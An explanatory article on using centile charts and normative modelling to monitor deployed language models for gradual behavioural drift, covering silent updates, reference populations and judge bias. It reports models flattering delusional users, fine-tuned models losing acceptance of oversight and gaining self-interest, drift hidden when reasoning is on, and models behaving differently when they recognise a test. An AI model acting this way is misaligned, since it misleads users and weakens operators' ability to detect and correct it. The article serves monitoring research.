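# Using centile charts to detect gradual drift in deployed AI systems

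## What a centile chart is and how it could apply to an AI system

A centile chart shows how a measurement varies across a population, and how that variation changes with age or some other quantity. A familiar example is the growth chart, which doctors use to track children's height and weight. Brain researchers use the same method, which they call normative modeling. In principle, it could also define a normal range for the behavior of deployed AI systems and help an operator notice when one is slowly drifting out of that range. The calculations would be the same, but whether the results would be meaningful depends on how closely a collection of AI systems resembles a population of children, and in several respects the resemblance is poor.

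On a height chart, age runs along the bottom and height up the side. The middle curve marks the median: at any age, half of the children in the reference population are shorter than the curve and half are taller. The curves above and below it mark other centiles. A centile is the percentage of the reference population, at the same age, that measures at or below a given value. Liegl and Pan (2026), in *The Science of Growth Monitoring*, list curves from the 3rd to the 97th centile on the charts of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Each measurement of a child is one point on the chart. If a boy's point falls on the 25th-centile curve, a quarter of the boys his age are his height or shorter, which is not by itself a sign of illness. The chart compares him only with boys his own age. A fixed cut-off in centimeters can't do this, because 110 cm is tall for a four-year-old but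 short for a seven-year-old.

The oldest well-known growth record lacked this comparison. *Design and other methodological considerations*, a paper on charts for fetuses and newborns, describes how Count Philibert Gueneau de Montbeillard measured his son about every six months from 1759 to 1777. Montbeillard could see that the boy was growing, but he could not tell whether the growth was usual because the record included no other boys.

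A z-score expresses the same position as a number of standard deviations from the median. A centile's z-score is found from the point on a normal distribution (the bell curve) that has the same percentage of the population at or below it. The formula is z = Φ⁻¹(p/100), where p is the centile and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. The 50th centile becomes 0, the 84th about +1, the 97.7th +2 and the 2.3rd −2. If the measurements at a given age already follow a bell curve, the z-score is the measurement minus the median, divided by the standard deviation. Z-scores are especially useful at the extremes, where centiles bunch together. The step from the 99th centile to the 99.9th, for example, covers about three quarters of a standard deviation. *Z-Score Reference Values for Height in Turkish Children* reports that many researchers prefer z-scores partly because they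 describe children outside the normal limits more accurately and are easier to use in further calculations. For children under two, American experts recommend a closer look when the z-score is above +2 or below −2.

Neuroimaging researchers adopted the idea because their usual study design, which compares the average brain of a group of patients with that of a healthy group, could not assess one person. In *Evidence for embracing normative modeling*, Rutherford, Barkema and colleagues (2023) object that this design assumes the members of each group are alike. If two patients have abnormalities in different places, averaging can hide both. A normative model uses a large healthy sample to estimate how a measure such as cortical thickness varies with age, sex and scanner, and gives each person a z-score for each brain region. In *Normative Modelling in Neuroimaging*, Alyas, Horsley and colleagues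 (2025) show the difference on a 19-year-old woman with epilepsy. Ordinary regression on 20 healthy controls produced a noisy map with widespread thickening of the cortex. When they used the same 20 people only to adjust a ready-made normative model to the local scanner, the map showed widespread thinning. There is no independent proof that the second map is right, but 20 people are too few to estimate reliably how thickness changes with age, and the normative model takes that information from its large sample.

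### What drift is and where it comes from

Drift means a lasting change in how a deployed system behaves under comparable conditions. The change must be lasting because language models have some ordinary randomness and can answer the same question differently on two tries. Conditions must be comparable because answers can also change when the questions do, even if the system hasn't changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses a narrower term, disposition drift, for change in a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown.

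Many businesses use a language model by sending text to a provider's API (a programming interface) and specifying a model name. The provider can change the system behind that name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) calls such a change a silent update when it materially affects users and the provider does not disclose it. The paper sorts changes by layer. In the model layer, the provider alters the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, or stores them at lower precision. In the system layer, it rewrites the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), replaces a safety filter or routes some requests to another model. In the surface layer, it may substitute one model for another mid-session. The name deepseek-chat has been continuously available since May 2024, while the model behind it went through several versions. All nine providers in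 the study also offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two published a central list of which version each general name currently refers to. None gave outsiders a way to check that the model they receive is the one in the published safety tests.

Behavior also changes within a single long conversation. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 20-turn conversations in which a second model played a trusting user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, and graded every turn. In its ordinary chat window, ChatGPT-4o recommended outside help most often around the fourth turn and less often after that. ChatGPT-5 rarely recommended it at first but did so increasingly often. Averaged over whole conversations, the two rates were nearly equal. A centile chart should treat this kind of change as normal, just as it treats children getting taller with age.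 If AI systems in general give way to users more after forty turns than after ten, the curves should rise with conversation length, and a system has drifted only if it behaves differently from before *at the same length*.

Agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, can also drift because of notes they keep between tasks. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarizing can lose facts, a clumsy workaround can become a habit, and accumulated bias can lead the agent away from its original instructions, all without any change to the model's weights. This is probably the most gradual cause of drift and so the best suited to a chart, but it is easy to confuse with other causes. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) reports that safety violations rose over time in agents both with and without memory. The incoming email had changed,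 so the rise was not evidence about the effect of memory.

A changed mix of users has the same effect. A homework helper that gains thousands of younger pupils in September will receive more mistaken claims, and its readings may move although the system has not changed. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) sets out the standard machine-learning terms, which are data drift when the inputs change and concept drift when the relation between an input and the desired output changes. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) groups silent provider updates, shifting inputs and overlong prompts together as model drift. That grouping is reasonable for an engineer who mainly needs to know that the output has got worse, but a centile chart needs a narrower one, because new users are not drift under the definition above. Their arrival will still look exactly like drift on the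 chart unless the operator adjusts for it or puts the same fixed questions to the system every month.

### Two documented changes

Kirgis and colleagues also found that the behavior of gpt-5-chat-latest changed while its name stayed the same. According to OpenAI's documentation, that name points to the GPT-5 snapshot that ChatGPT currently uses. An existing benchmark, SpiralBench, had results from mid-August 2025, shortly after the launch of ChatGPT-5, and Kirgis and colleagues tested the model again in early October. They compared the two runs on the same 14 opening prompts, using GPT-5 to score the answers. In August the tested model showed roughly ten times as much negative behavior (flattery, escalation, support for delusions, harmful advice) as positive behavior (pushback, calming, redirection, referral to help). In October it showed more positive than negative behavior, by a factor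 of the same order of magnitude.

ChatGPT-4o scored about the same in both runs, which makes it less likely that a difference in procedure produced the reversal. The size of the reversal is less certain, because fourteen conversations are a small sample and the research assistants who graded the October conversations by hand put positive behavior ahead by only about 5 to 2. Two readings also can't show whether the change came in one step or gradually, though a model name that is moved from one snapshot to the next suggests a step. The study followed one system over time, as Montbeillard followed one child, and had no population of comparable systems to show how much change is usual.

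An earlier comparison, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), drew far more attention. It compared the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the June versions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of sensitive questions it answered directly fell from 21% to 5%. Both versions were dated snapshots that customers could select by name, so the study measured differences between successive versions, not the effect of a silent swap. It also included a null test, which many other studies lack. A null test compares an unchanged system with itself to measure how much apparent change is only noise. On an opinion survey, two runs of the same version of GPT-3.5 disagreed on 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, while 27% of answers changed between the versions.

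Narayanan and Kapoor replied, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, that a change in behavior is not the same as a loss of ability. The paper they were answering had at that point tested only primes. They tried composite numbers and found that GPT-4 had mostly been guessing, "prime" in March and "composite" in June. A later version of the paper added 500 composites and still found that accuracy fell to 51%, but it also reported that the June model called almost all the numbers composite and that its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. This looks more like a change in how the model answers than a lost skill. A centile chart could be misread in the same way, because it can show that a score has moved, but finding the cause takes other evidence.

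### From children to deployments

Charting AI behavior requires a counterpart for each element of the growth chart. Suppose a company supplies one language model to 400 customers, each with its own system prompt, tools and users. Each customer's setup is a deployment. One deployment answers questions about bank accounts, and another helps with homework. Every month the company gives each deployment a deference score from 0 to 100, which measures how readily the assistant gives way when a user insists on something false. The company plots this score against the deployment's average conversation length in turns.

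| Growth chart | Chart of AI behavior | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Child | Unit, whatever counts as one individual | One deployment |
| Height | Behavioral measure | Monthly deference score |
| Age | Covariate, a variable on which the normal range may depend | Average conversation length in turns |
| Healthy children | Reference population | The 400 deployments |

Suppose scores follow a bell curve at each conversation length, with a median of 20 and a standard deviation of 6 among deployments averaging 10 turns, and a median of 32 and a standard deviation of 8 among those averaging 40. A deployment that scores 32 at 10 turns has a z-score of (32 − 20)/6 = +2, which puts it at the 97.7th centile. At 40 turns, the same score is the median. About nine of the 400 deployments would lie above the 97.7th centile in any month through ordinary variation, so a high score is at most a reason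 to investigate.

The chart should be most useful for detecting slow change. If a deployment scores 17 at 10 turns and gains one point a month, it will score 26 after nine months. An alarm set at 32 would not have gone off, and the score would not be near the outer curve, but the deployment would have risen from the 31st centile to the 84th. Whether that rise is unusual depends on how much healthy deployments fluctuate from month to month, which the curves alone don't show.

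The comparison with children is loose in two ways. A child gets older between measurements, so each new point lands further to the right, but a deployment's average conversation length may not change, in which case its monthly points stack vertically and the chart does not show the passage of time. The 400 deployments also share a single model, so a silent update could move all of them at once, as if every child in the country had grown two centimeters overnight, while leaving their ranking much as it was. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) doubts that AI systems form a population in the required sense.

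Nobody appears to have published a centile chart of how deployed AI systems behave. The full method is a proposal, and researchers have tested only parts of it. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) propose a related method, a versioned profile of each system that would cover traits such as resistance to suggestion and include monitoring for drift. Kaplan has run experiments comparing two small open models with retrained copies of themselves. With 30 questions per trait, Kaplan's test can detect a shift of roughly 3 percentage points if the model initially gave the desired answer nearly every time. If the model's answers vary more, the shift must be at least 6 to 11 points. The experiments did not include a population of deployments, so they could not produce centiles.

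## Choosing the reference population

The example in the previous section used all 400 of the company's deployments as the reference population, regardless of how well they were working. The company could have used only those it believed to be working well, or charted conversations or whole models instead of deployments. Each choice gives different curves, and so a different list of systems to investigate.

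### Reference or standard

Makers of growth charts distinguish a reference from a standard. A reference describes how the children of one place and period grow, and it excludes few of them. A standard shows how children should grow, so its makers include only those growing up in good conditions.

Researchers disagree about which children and pregnancies are healthy enough to include. Ohuma, Njim and Sharps (2018), in *Current Issues in the Development of Foetal Growth References and Standards*, reviewed 20 studies that built charts for pregnancy. Several of these excluded only mothers with conditions such as high blood pressure or diabetes. The INTERGROWTH-21st Project, which aimed to create a single standard for the whole world, also required mothers to be at least 153 cm tall, have a body mass index of at least 18.5 and below 30, and live less than 1,600 meters above sea level. In an earlier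 comparison that Ohuma and colleagues cite, the share of measurements classed as abnormal ranged from 2.6% to 23.6%, depending on which of three common charts was used.

*Evaluation of the INTERGROWTH-21st project newborn standard for use in Canada* applied two birth-weight charts to the same 2.75 million births. On the national reference, 2.27% of babies fell below the 3rd centile and 3.55% above the 97th, not far from the expected 3% at each end. On the INTERGROWTH standard, the figures were 0.87% and 9.63%. About 24,000 babies were therefore below the 3rd centile on the standard, compared with about 62,500 on the reference. In the smaller group, 46 in every 1,000 died or fell ill, compared with 31 in the larger group. But the smaller group included only 3.1% of all the babies who died or fell ill, while the larger group included 5.5%. A hospital that switched from the reference to the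 standard would have fewer false alarms about small babies but would miss more of the sick ones.

Switching to a standard can lower or raise the number of small children flagged. The World Health Organization based its 2006 standard on children whose mothers breastfed and did not smoke, as *Algorithms for converting estimates of child malnutrition based on the NCHS reference* explains. *Implications of adopting the WHO 2006 Child Growth Standard in the UK* reports that British one-year-olds were 0.15 times as likely to count as underweight on this standard as on the UK's 1990 reference. In rural Malawi, 8.5 times as many infants up to four months old counted as wasted (too light for their length) on the standard as on an older American reference, according to *Implication of New WHO Growth Standards on Identification of Risk Factors*. The two studies compared the standard with different older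 charts, which may explain part of the contrast.

For AI systems, the distinction matters most when the whole population has a problem. Suppose all 400 deployments had run on the August 2025 version of gpt-5-chat-latest, which often flattered users. On a descriptive reference, a deployment with the typical level of sycophancy would have been at the 50th centile. A standard could have exposed the problem, provided the company had some healthy deployments to build it from.

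It is harder to judge whether a deployment is healthy than whether a mother and baby are. A company could include a deployment if reviewers had read a sample of its conversations and found nothing wrong, if it had run for six months without an incident, or if its underlying model had passed the company's safety tests. None of these proves much alone, since users may not report incidents and a safety test may not resemble the customer's setup. The company should not select deployments by the score that the chart displays. INTERGROWTH selected mothers by their health and surroundings, and did not exclude babies for being small. If the company excluded every deployment with a deference score above 30, any higher score would look abnormal on the chart, even if healthy deployments sometimes score that high.

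Suppose 300 of the 400 deployments pass such a review. Among those averaging 10 turns, the median is 18 and the standard deviation is 5, instead of 20 and 6 in the full set. A z-score of +2 then corresponds to 28 rather than 32. If all 400 deployments averaged 10 turns, about 36 would score above 28, compared with nine above 32.

The company must also decide whether banking assistants and homework helpers belong on the same chart. Growth researchers similarly disagree about whether countries should share one. *International versus national growth charts for identifying small and large-for-gestational age newborns* found that the effect of replacing national charts with the INTERGROWTH standard varied from north to south across 15 European countries, and concluded that charts should account for differences between populations. Supporters of a single standard reply that these differences come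 mainly from nutrition and living conditions, so a separate chart for each country would make the effects of poverty look normal. The company likewise has to judge whether homework helpers have a good reason to be more deferential than banking assistants or are simply worse.

INTERGROWTH decided in advance not to pool a site's data if the site's curve differed from the combined curve by half a standard deviation or more at any stage of pregnancy. Under the same rule, if the standard deviation were 6 points, homework helpers that averaged 3 points above the combined curve would need their own chart. Ohuma and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a convention, but fixing it in advance stops a company from choosing which data to pool after seeing which customers would be flagged.

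### What counts as one individual

On a growth chart, one child is obviously one individual. An AI company has at least five candidates, and each suits a different question.

| Unit | Question the chart can answer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Models from different makers | Is this product unusual among those on the market? | There are few models, and new ones soon replace them |
| Training runs of one recipe | Did this run turn out as the recipe usually does? | Repeating a large run costs too much |
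| Deployments of one model | Is this customer's setup behaving unlike the others? | A change to the shared model moves them all |
| Conversations | Is this conversation unusual for its length and topic? | Much depends on what the user says |
| Single outputs | Is this answer unusual? | Many outputs come from few sources |

A training recipe here means the model's design, training data and training settings. Two runs of the same recipe differ only in their random seed, a number that determines things like the model's starting weights and the order of the training data.

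The deployment is the natural unit for slow drift because it lasts for months, and somebody is responsible for it and can repair it. A conversation can go badly wrong, but it ends too soon to drift in the sense used here. However, a chart of deployments can miss trouble in individual conversations. If 998 conversations in a month score 20 for deference and two score 100, the deployment's average is 20.16, which is almost exactly the median on the original chart.

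An upgrade also raises the question of whether the new model version is the same individual grown older or a new one. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, John Burden treats a model as a "brand new black box" after a developer has fine-tuned it (trained it further) to correct a fault, because nobody can predict what else the training changed. Every test would then have to be repeated.

The comparison with a growing child is also weak because there is no normal range for a step such as GPT-4's change from its March 2023 version to its June version, which only one model made. Age works as a covariate for children because a great many of them pass through the same ages in much the same way. Language models also don't seem to develop as children do. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) compared vocabulary growth in 1,841 children with word learning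 in small language models. Older children gained more from each additional word they heard, whereas the models' proportional gain from additional data stayed constant.

Whether an upgraded system counts as the same individual depends on the unit. If the unit is the deployment, a homework helper that receives a new model is still the same individual, because the customer is still using the same service. The operator should record the upgrade in its history as a likely cause of any jump. If the unit is the model, the new version is a new individual without a history. The version number should not replace age on the chart in either case, because the curves would then rise whenever an upgrade made the assistants more deferential, and the fault would look like normal growth.

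### Whether AI systems form a population

Burden also has a broader objection, which applies to any centile chart. A centile is norm-referenced, meaning it describes an individual by comparison with others. IQ scores do this too, and they depend on a large population that changes slowly. Leading AI models are so expensive to train that only a few exist at each scale, and the next generation is larger and different. A model could therefore fall from the 80th centile to the 40th without changing, because its competitors had improved. Burden recommends criterion-referenced measures instead, which compare each system with a fixed standard. A company might require, for instance, that an assistant give way to false claims in no more than 5% of cases. Burden concedes that fixed criteria require a better understanding of the property being measured, which the company in this example would need to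 justify a limit of 5% rather than 2%.

Part of the objection depends on whether training the same design on the same data always produces similar systems, which Burden could not answer in 2024. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) tested this with small models. The team trained 45 models and added five existing ones, which gave them ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Within each size, only the seed varied. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent. To find exceptions, they compared each run's accuracy with the mean for the ten runs of its size, much as a doctor uses a growth chart, and looked for runs more than 2 standard deviations away. Two of the 50 runs stood out, both at the largest size, and the difference was real, since these were also the only two runs in which the training error had suddenly spiked.

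Ten runs are still a very small reference population. Each run helps set the average and spread it is judged against, so no run out of ten can have a z-score beyond 3, however strange it is. If two runs fail equally badly, neither can exceed 2. Runs with similar totals can also behave differently. On individual questions, two runs agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement).

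*PolyPythias* partly addresses the problem of cost. It used statistical patterns in the weights, learned from models of 31 to 160 million parameters, to identify the 410-million-parameter runs that ended up performing badly. If that held more widely, a developer could learn about normal variation from small models, which are cheaper to train. But the test involved only ten large runs, two of them extreme, and even the largest models were tiny by commercial standards.

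Other small-model studies point to the opposite problem, runs that are too alike. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (Cacioli, 2026) trained 45 models on speech addressed to children, with five seeds for each of nine combinations of model size and training time. It measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. After 20 passes through the data, the smallest models averaged 42.0, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across seeds. A normal range of 2 standard deviations either way would run from 41.8 to 42.2. Models trained for only ten passes averaged 48.5, about 65 standard deviations above that mean. With a range this narrow, every deliberate change to the recipe, however harmless, would be an extreme outlier, so the z-score could not be used to decide which changes matter. Frank likewise found much less variation in learning among language models than among children, even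 after varying the training data.

The width of the band also depends on what is measured. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs of additional training on a 35-billion-parameter model, with only the seed changed. All three models did all their reasoning in Greek, and their average reasoning length ranged from 132 to 152 words. But the share of questions on which the model never produced the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. The band for missing answers would therefore be so wide that a deployment could get much worse without leaving it. Language choice has the opposite problem, because its standard deviation is zero and a z-score can't be calculated.

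None of this gives much support to a chart of leading models from different makers, and Burden's objection still holds for that chart. The objection is weaker against a chart of deployments. A company may have hundreds of deployments at once, all running on identical weights, so they vary because of their system prompts, tools and users, not because of differences between training runs. The company can check directly whether this variation stays stable from month to month. It still needs a fixed criterion alongside the chart to catch silent updates that shift every deployment at once.

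### How many independent units there are

Outputs from the same deployment share a system prompt and a group of users, so they tend to resemble one another, and each new one adds less information than an output from a different deployment. A company with only 20 deployments could easily collect 10,000 single outputs as its reference population, but they would contain less information than 10,000 outputs drawn from many more deployments.

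The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this resemblance. It is the share of the total variation that lies between deployments and not within them. If n is the total number of outputs and m the number from each deployment, the effective number of independent outputs is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC).

The denominator, known as the design effect, is the factor by which the resemblance inflates the variance of an average. The effective number is n when the ICC is 0, because outputs from one deployment are then no more alike than any others. It falls to the number of deployments when the ICC is 1, since every output from a deployment then gets the same score.

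In the example, m is 500. At an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.1 = 50.9, so the 10,000 outputs give an effective sample size of about 196. Collecting another 10,000 from the same deployments raises this only to 198, and collecting more from them can never raise it above 200. Spreading the original 10,000 over 40 deployments would raise it to 386.

The ICC can be much higher than 0.1. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, gave AI agents the same questions repeatedly and found values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks. They grouped the answers by question, so their figures are relevant to an operator who puts the same fixed questions to a system many times, but can't be used to estimate the resemblance within a deployment. With 100 questions, ten repeats of each and an ICC of 0.5, the 1,000 answers give about as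 much information as 182 independent ones.

Even 196 is too high if the chart is meant to compare deployments, because the formula applies to the overall average. The spread between deployments has to be estimated from only 20 deployments. On average, fewer than one of the 20 would lie above the 97.7th centile, so the data give almost no information about where that curve belongs. The 400 deployments in the original example are a much better basis, but they all use the same model, so they count as only one observation for a question about AI models in general.

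### A percentile range already tried on language models

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried something close to a normal range inside language models, with single responses as the units. They measured activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it produces text, in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They had each model answer 240 questions while playing each of 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost, and then answer them again as the ordinary assistant. For each role, they averaged the activations over the words of the responses. They then subtracted the average for full role-play from the average for the ordinary assistant. The difference is a direction in activation space, which they call the Assistant Axis. Projecting a response onto it reduces thousands of numbers to one. If h is the response's activation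 and v the axis, the projection is the dot product ⟨h, v⟩, which is high when the model behaves like the ordinary assistant and low when it acts as another character.

Lu and colleagues measured how this number changes over a conversation by having another AI model play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each of four subjects. In coding and writing conversations, the projection stayed within the assistant's usual range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, it fell well below that range. Turn number is only partly comparable to age on a growth chart, because the model's position depended mostly on what the user had just said, whereas a child's height this year depends heavily on last year's height. The content of the user's latest message predicted much of the projection of the next response (R² between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 would be perfect prediction),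 but hardly predicted the change from the previous response (R² of 0.10). The topic therefore matters at least as much as the number of turns.

Lu and colleagues also used a percentile as a limit. Their procedure, activation capping, raises any projection below a threshold up to that threshold and leaves higher ones unchanged. To set the threshold, they tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections from 912,000 responses, some from the ordinary assistant and some from role-play. The 25th best balanced preventing harmful answers with preserving the model's abilities. With the best settings, harmful answers to prompts that pushed the model into a bad persona fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on the ability tests.

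The 25th percentile was also roughly where the ordinary assistant's average response lay. That is surprisingly low for the persona that defines the top of the axis, and it shows how much a percentile depends on the reference population. The researchers generated a mixture of responses that included role-play, rather than sampling real use or selecting healthy responses. A different proportion of role-play would have given the same response a different percentile. The threshold is therefore best understood as a setting that worked well in tests, not as the edge of a normal range.

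In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) tested whether the threshold holds outside English. They translated a sample of the roles and questions into 30 other languages and ran them on Qwen3-32B. For each language, they recorded the model's average activation when it was playing no role, projected it onto the English axis and compared it with the English threshold. The model's ordinary state was above the threshold in English but below it in all 30 other languages, so capping would have altered its normal behavior in those languages. The shortfall was generally larger for languages that make up a smaller share of the web.

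The result does not prove that the model is less of an assistant in Swahili. The threshold sits close to the ordinary English state, so a small shift is enough to fall below it. The axis also changes with language. Yoo and colleagues derived a separate axis for each language and found that similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, where 1 means the same direction. Two independent English runs agreed at 0.97 and two Swahili runs at 0.89, so random error is unlikely to explain the low Swahili similarity. If "assistant-like" points in a different direction in Swahili, the English axis will give a low reading even when the model is behaving well. No human checked the translations, and errors in them could also have shifted the readings. Yoo and colleagues suggest that each language may need its own threshold, much as some growth researchers want a separate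 chart for each country.

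## Choosing what to measure and which covariates to adjust for

The company could measure the deference score from the earlier examples in several ways. It could ask every deployment a fixed set of questions and have a judge (another AI model) score the answers. It could read the model's internal activations, as Lu and colleagues did for the Assistant Axis. Or it could have a judge score a sample of real user conversations. The choice determines which kinds of drift the chart will miss and how many covariates it needs.

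### Three kinds of measure

Fixed questions require the least access, since anyone who can send text to a deployment can ask them. For example, one question might have the user insist that 7 × 8 is 54. Because the questions stay the same, a change in who uses the system can't affect the score. But the score covers only the behavior the questions test, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently during it.

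The answers need a judge because their wording varies too much to compare directly. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent the same prompts repeatedly to two unchanged models. At temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from word choice, the number of distinct answers was still 24% of the number of runs for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for llama3.1-8b. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every run gave a new answer, and two answers to the same prompt shared only about half their vocabulary. If drift were measured by word overlap, this harmless rephrasing would be counted as drift.

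Reading activations requires the model's weights, which providers of closed models normally keep private. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) take such readings along seven directions like the Assistant Axis, one for each trait. Kaplan applied their code to retrained models and found the readings sensitive but not specific. Training on correct medical advice shifted one model's power-seeking reading without making its answers any less aligned, and that shift was about twice as large as the further shift added by harmful advice. Internal readings also suit the 400 deployments poorly because they all run on the same weights, so every deployment will get the same reading unless the company includes each customer's system prompt.

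Statistics of live traffic come closest to measuring how the assistant treats real users, which is what the company cares about. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used an AI judge to assess 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 and found a severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion, in 0.076% of them. At that frequency, a deployment with 1,000 conversations a month would produce fewer than one such case on average, so its monthly rate would be almost useless for detecting drift.

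Live rates also depend heavily on what people talk about. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of traffic. If a tenth of all conversations moved from software to relationships, the overall rate would rise by about 0.7 percentage points without any change in the assistant.

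OpenAI has the longest published record of this kind. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four successive GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. For the typical kind, the rate varied more while one model was in service than it changed between models, though the largest changes came with new models. Revised system prompts may explain part of the variation within a model's service, but outsiders can't check because only the developer holds the conversations. Even the developer will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations if it samples only a million.

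### A test with known precision

The most carefully calibrated test so far uses fixed questions. Kaplan uses 30 stems for each trait. A stem is a question designed to reveal a tendency, such as whether the model would accept being stopped by its operator. Each stem has six paraphrases, giving 180 prompts per trait. One set covers self-interest (whether the model declines resources or access that its task doesn't require) and another covers acceptance of oversight. A third set, on harmful requests, has 35 questions without paraphrases. A judge sorts every reply into categories, only one of which counts as aligned, and the score is the percentage of aligned replies.

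The six paraphrases of a stem, like outputs from one deployment, are not independent, so Kaplan calculates uncertainty by resampling whole stems. Treating every reply as independent would have understated the variance by a factor of three in some comparisons.

The first step was a null test, in which each of 40 configurations (a model, its training and its settings) answered all the questions twice. On self-interest, the signed differences averaged 0.6 percentage points, but a typical pair of runs differed by about 3 points in either direction. The 95% interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. Without this test, an operator who sees a score fall by 3 points can't know that an unchanged model's score often falls that much.

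Kaplan uses the noise to calculate the minimum detectable drift, the smallest true change that the test would detect 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for significance at the 5% level and 0.84 for the 80% detection rate. The minimum is about 3 to 11 points for self-interest, as mentioned earlier, and 11 to 23 points for the short set of harmful requests. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of stems, so halving the detectable drift takes four times as many stems.

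At this precision, slow drift is hard to catch early. Suppose the deference score is the percentage of test prompts on which the assistant gives way, and one deployment's score rises by one percentage point a month. Comparing its latest answers with its first ones would reliably detect the change only after three to eleven months of drift. Running 180 prompts twice on each of the 400 deployments would also require 144,000 replies a month for a single trait.

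A better judge would hardly reduce the noise. When the judge scored 600 replies a second time, 98.5% got the same label, and its inconsistency accounted for only 2% to 16% of the noise in the self-interest comparisons. Most of the rest came from randomness in the models' answers. However, scoring a reply twice doesn't reveal mistakes that the judge makes both times.

Readings of the same unmodified model also varied by up to about 3 points between rented servers. One gap shrank from 2.8 points to 0.3 when Kaplan set aside replies based on a misreading of the question, so the server may not be the whole cause. Still, a company that moves its monthly test to new hardware could see a 3-point step in every series at once.

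A company should also not combine the traits it measures into one overall score. In a preliminary run on seven traits, harmful training lowered the combined score by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the self-interest score worsened by about 18.

### Drift that reasoning hides

Kaplan created drift of known strength by retraining two small open models on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of subtly harmful answers. Qwen3.5-9B can reason in writing before it answers, and this can be switched off. Llama 3.1 8B has no reasoning phase. The table gives the change in the self-interest score, in percentage points, compared with a copy of the same model trained only on correct answers.

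| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

When 75% of the training answers were harmful, the model drifted by 1.2 points with reasoning on, too little to distinguish from zero, and the same weights drifted by 30 points with reasoning off. On medical questions that were not in the training data, 2% of answers were harmful with reasoning on and 42% with it off. By this stage, the internal power-seeking reading had moved 71% of the way to its value in the model trained entirely on harmful answers.

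Very little reasoning is enough to hide the drift. In a separate run at 75% harmful, allowing at most 256 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning cut the drift from 21 points to 5, even though the model usually reached the limit before it had finished. Misaligned reasoning preceded an aligned answer in under 2% of replies, so deliberate concealment doesn't explain the drop. Kaplan suggests that the training mainly changed how the model answers directly, because the examples contained no reasoning, or that reasoning first lets its original safety training take effect again. Reasoning also pushes every model's score toward 100%, which leaves little room for differences, but that can't account for a gap of 30 points.

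These were two small models with deliberately induced drift, and nobody has shown that reasoning hides as much drift in a large commercial system. Still, a company that tests its deployments with reasoning on and later turns it off to save money may be running a configuration it has never tested.

### What a constant judge cancels

A judge with known faults can still measure change, provided its faults stay the same. Let θ be the true share of answers in which the assistant gives way. The judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the share of those answers that it labels correctly, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of the other answers that it labels correctly. The judged rate is then

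p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀),

a formula that Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, takes as a starting point. If the same judge scores the system on two dates, subtracting one rate from the other gives

p₂ − p₁ = (q₁ + q₀ − 1)(θ₂ − θ₁).

The constant false-alarm term cancels out, leaving only a factor that shrinks the measured change. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9. If the true rate rises from 20% to 30%, the judged rate rises from 22% to 28%. Both judged rates are off by 2 points and the 10-point rise appears as 6 points, but the direction is correct.

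*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recovers the true rate by estimating q₁ and q₀ from answers that people have also labeled, then solving the first equation for θ. A centile chart often doesn't need this correction. If q₁ and q₀ are the same for every deployment, the judge shrinks the differences between deployments and the change within any one of them by the same factor, so z-scores stay about the same. However, random noise doesn't shrink with the differences, so fewer of them can be detected.

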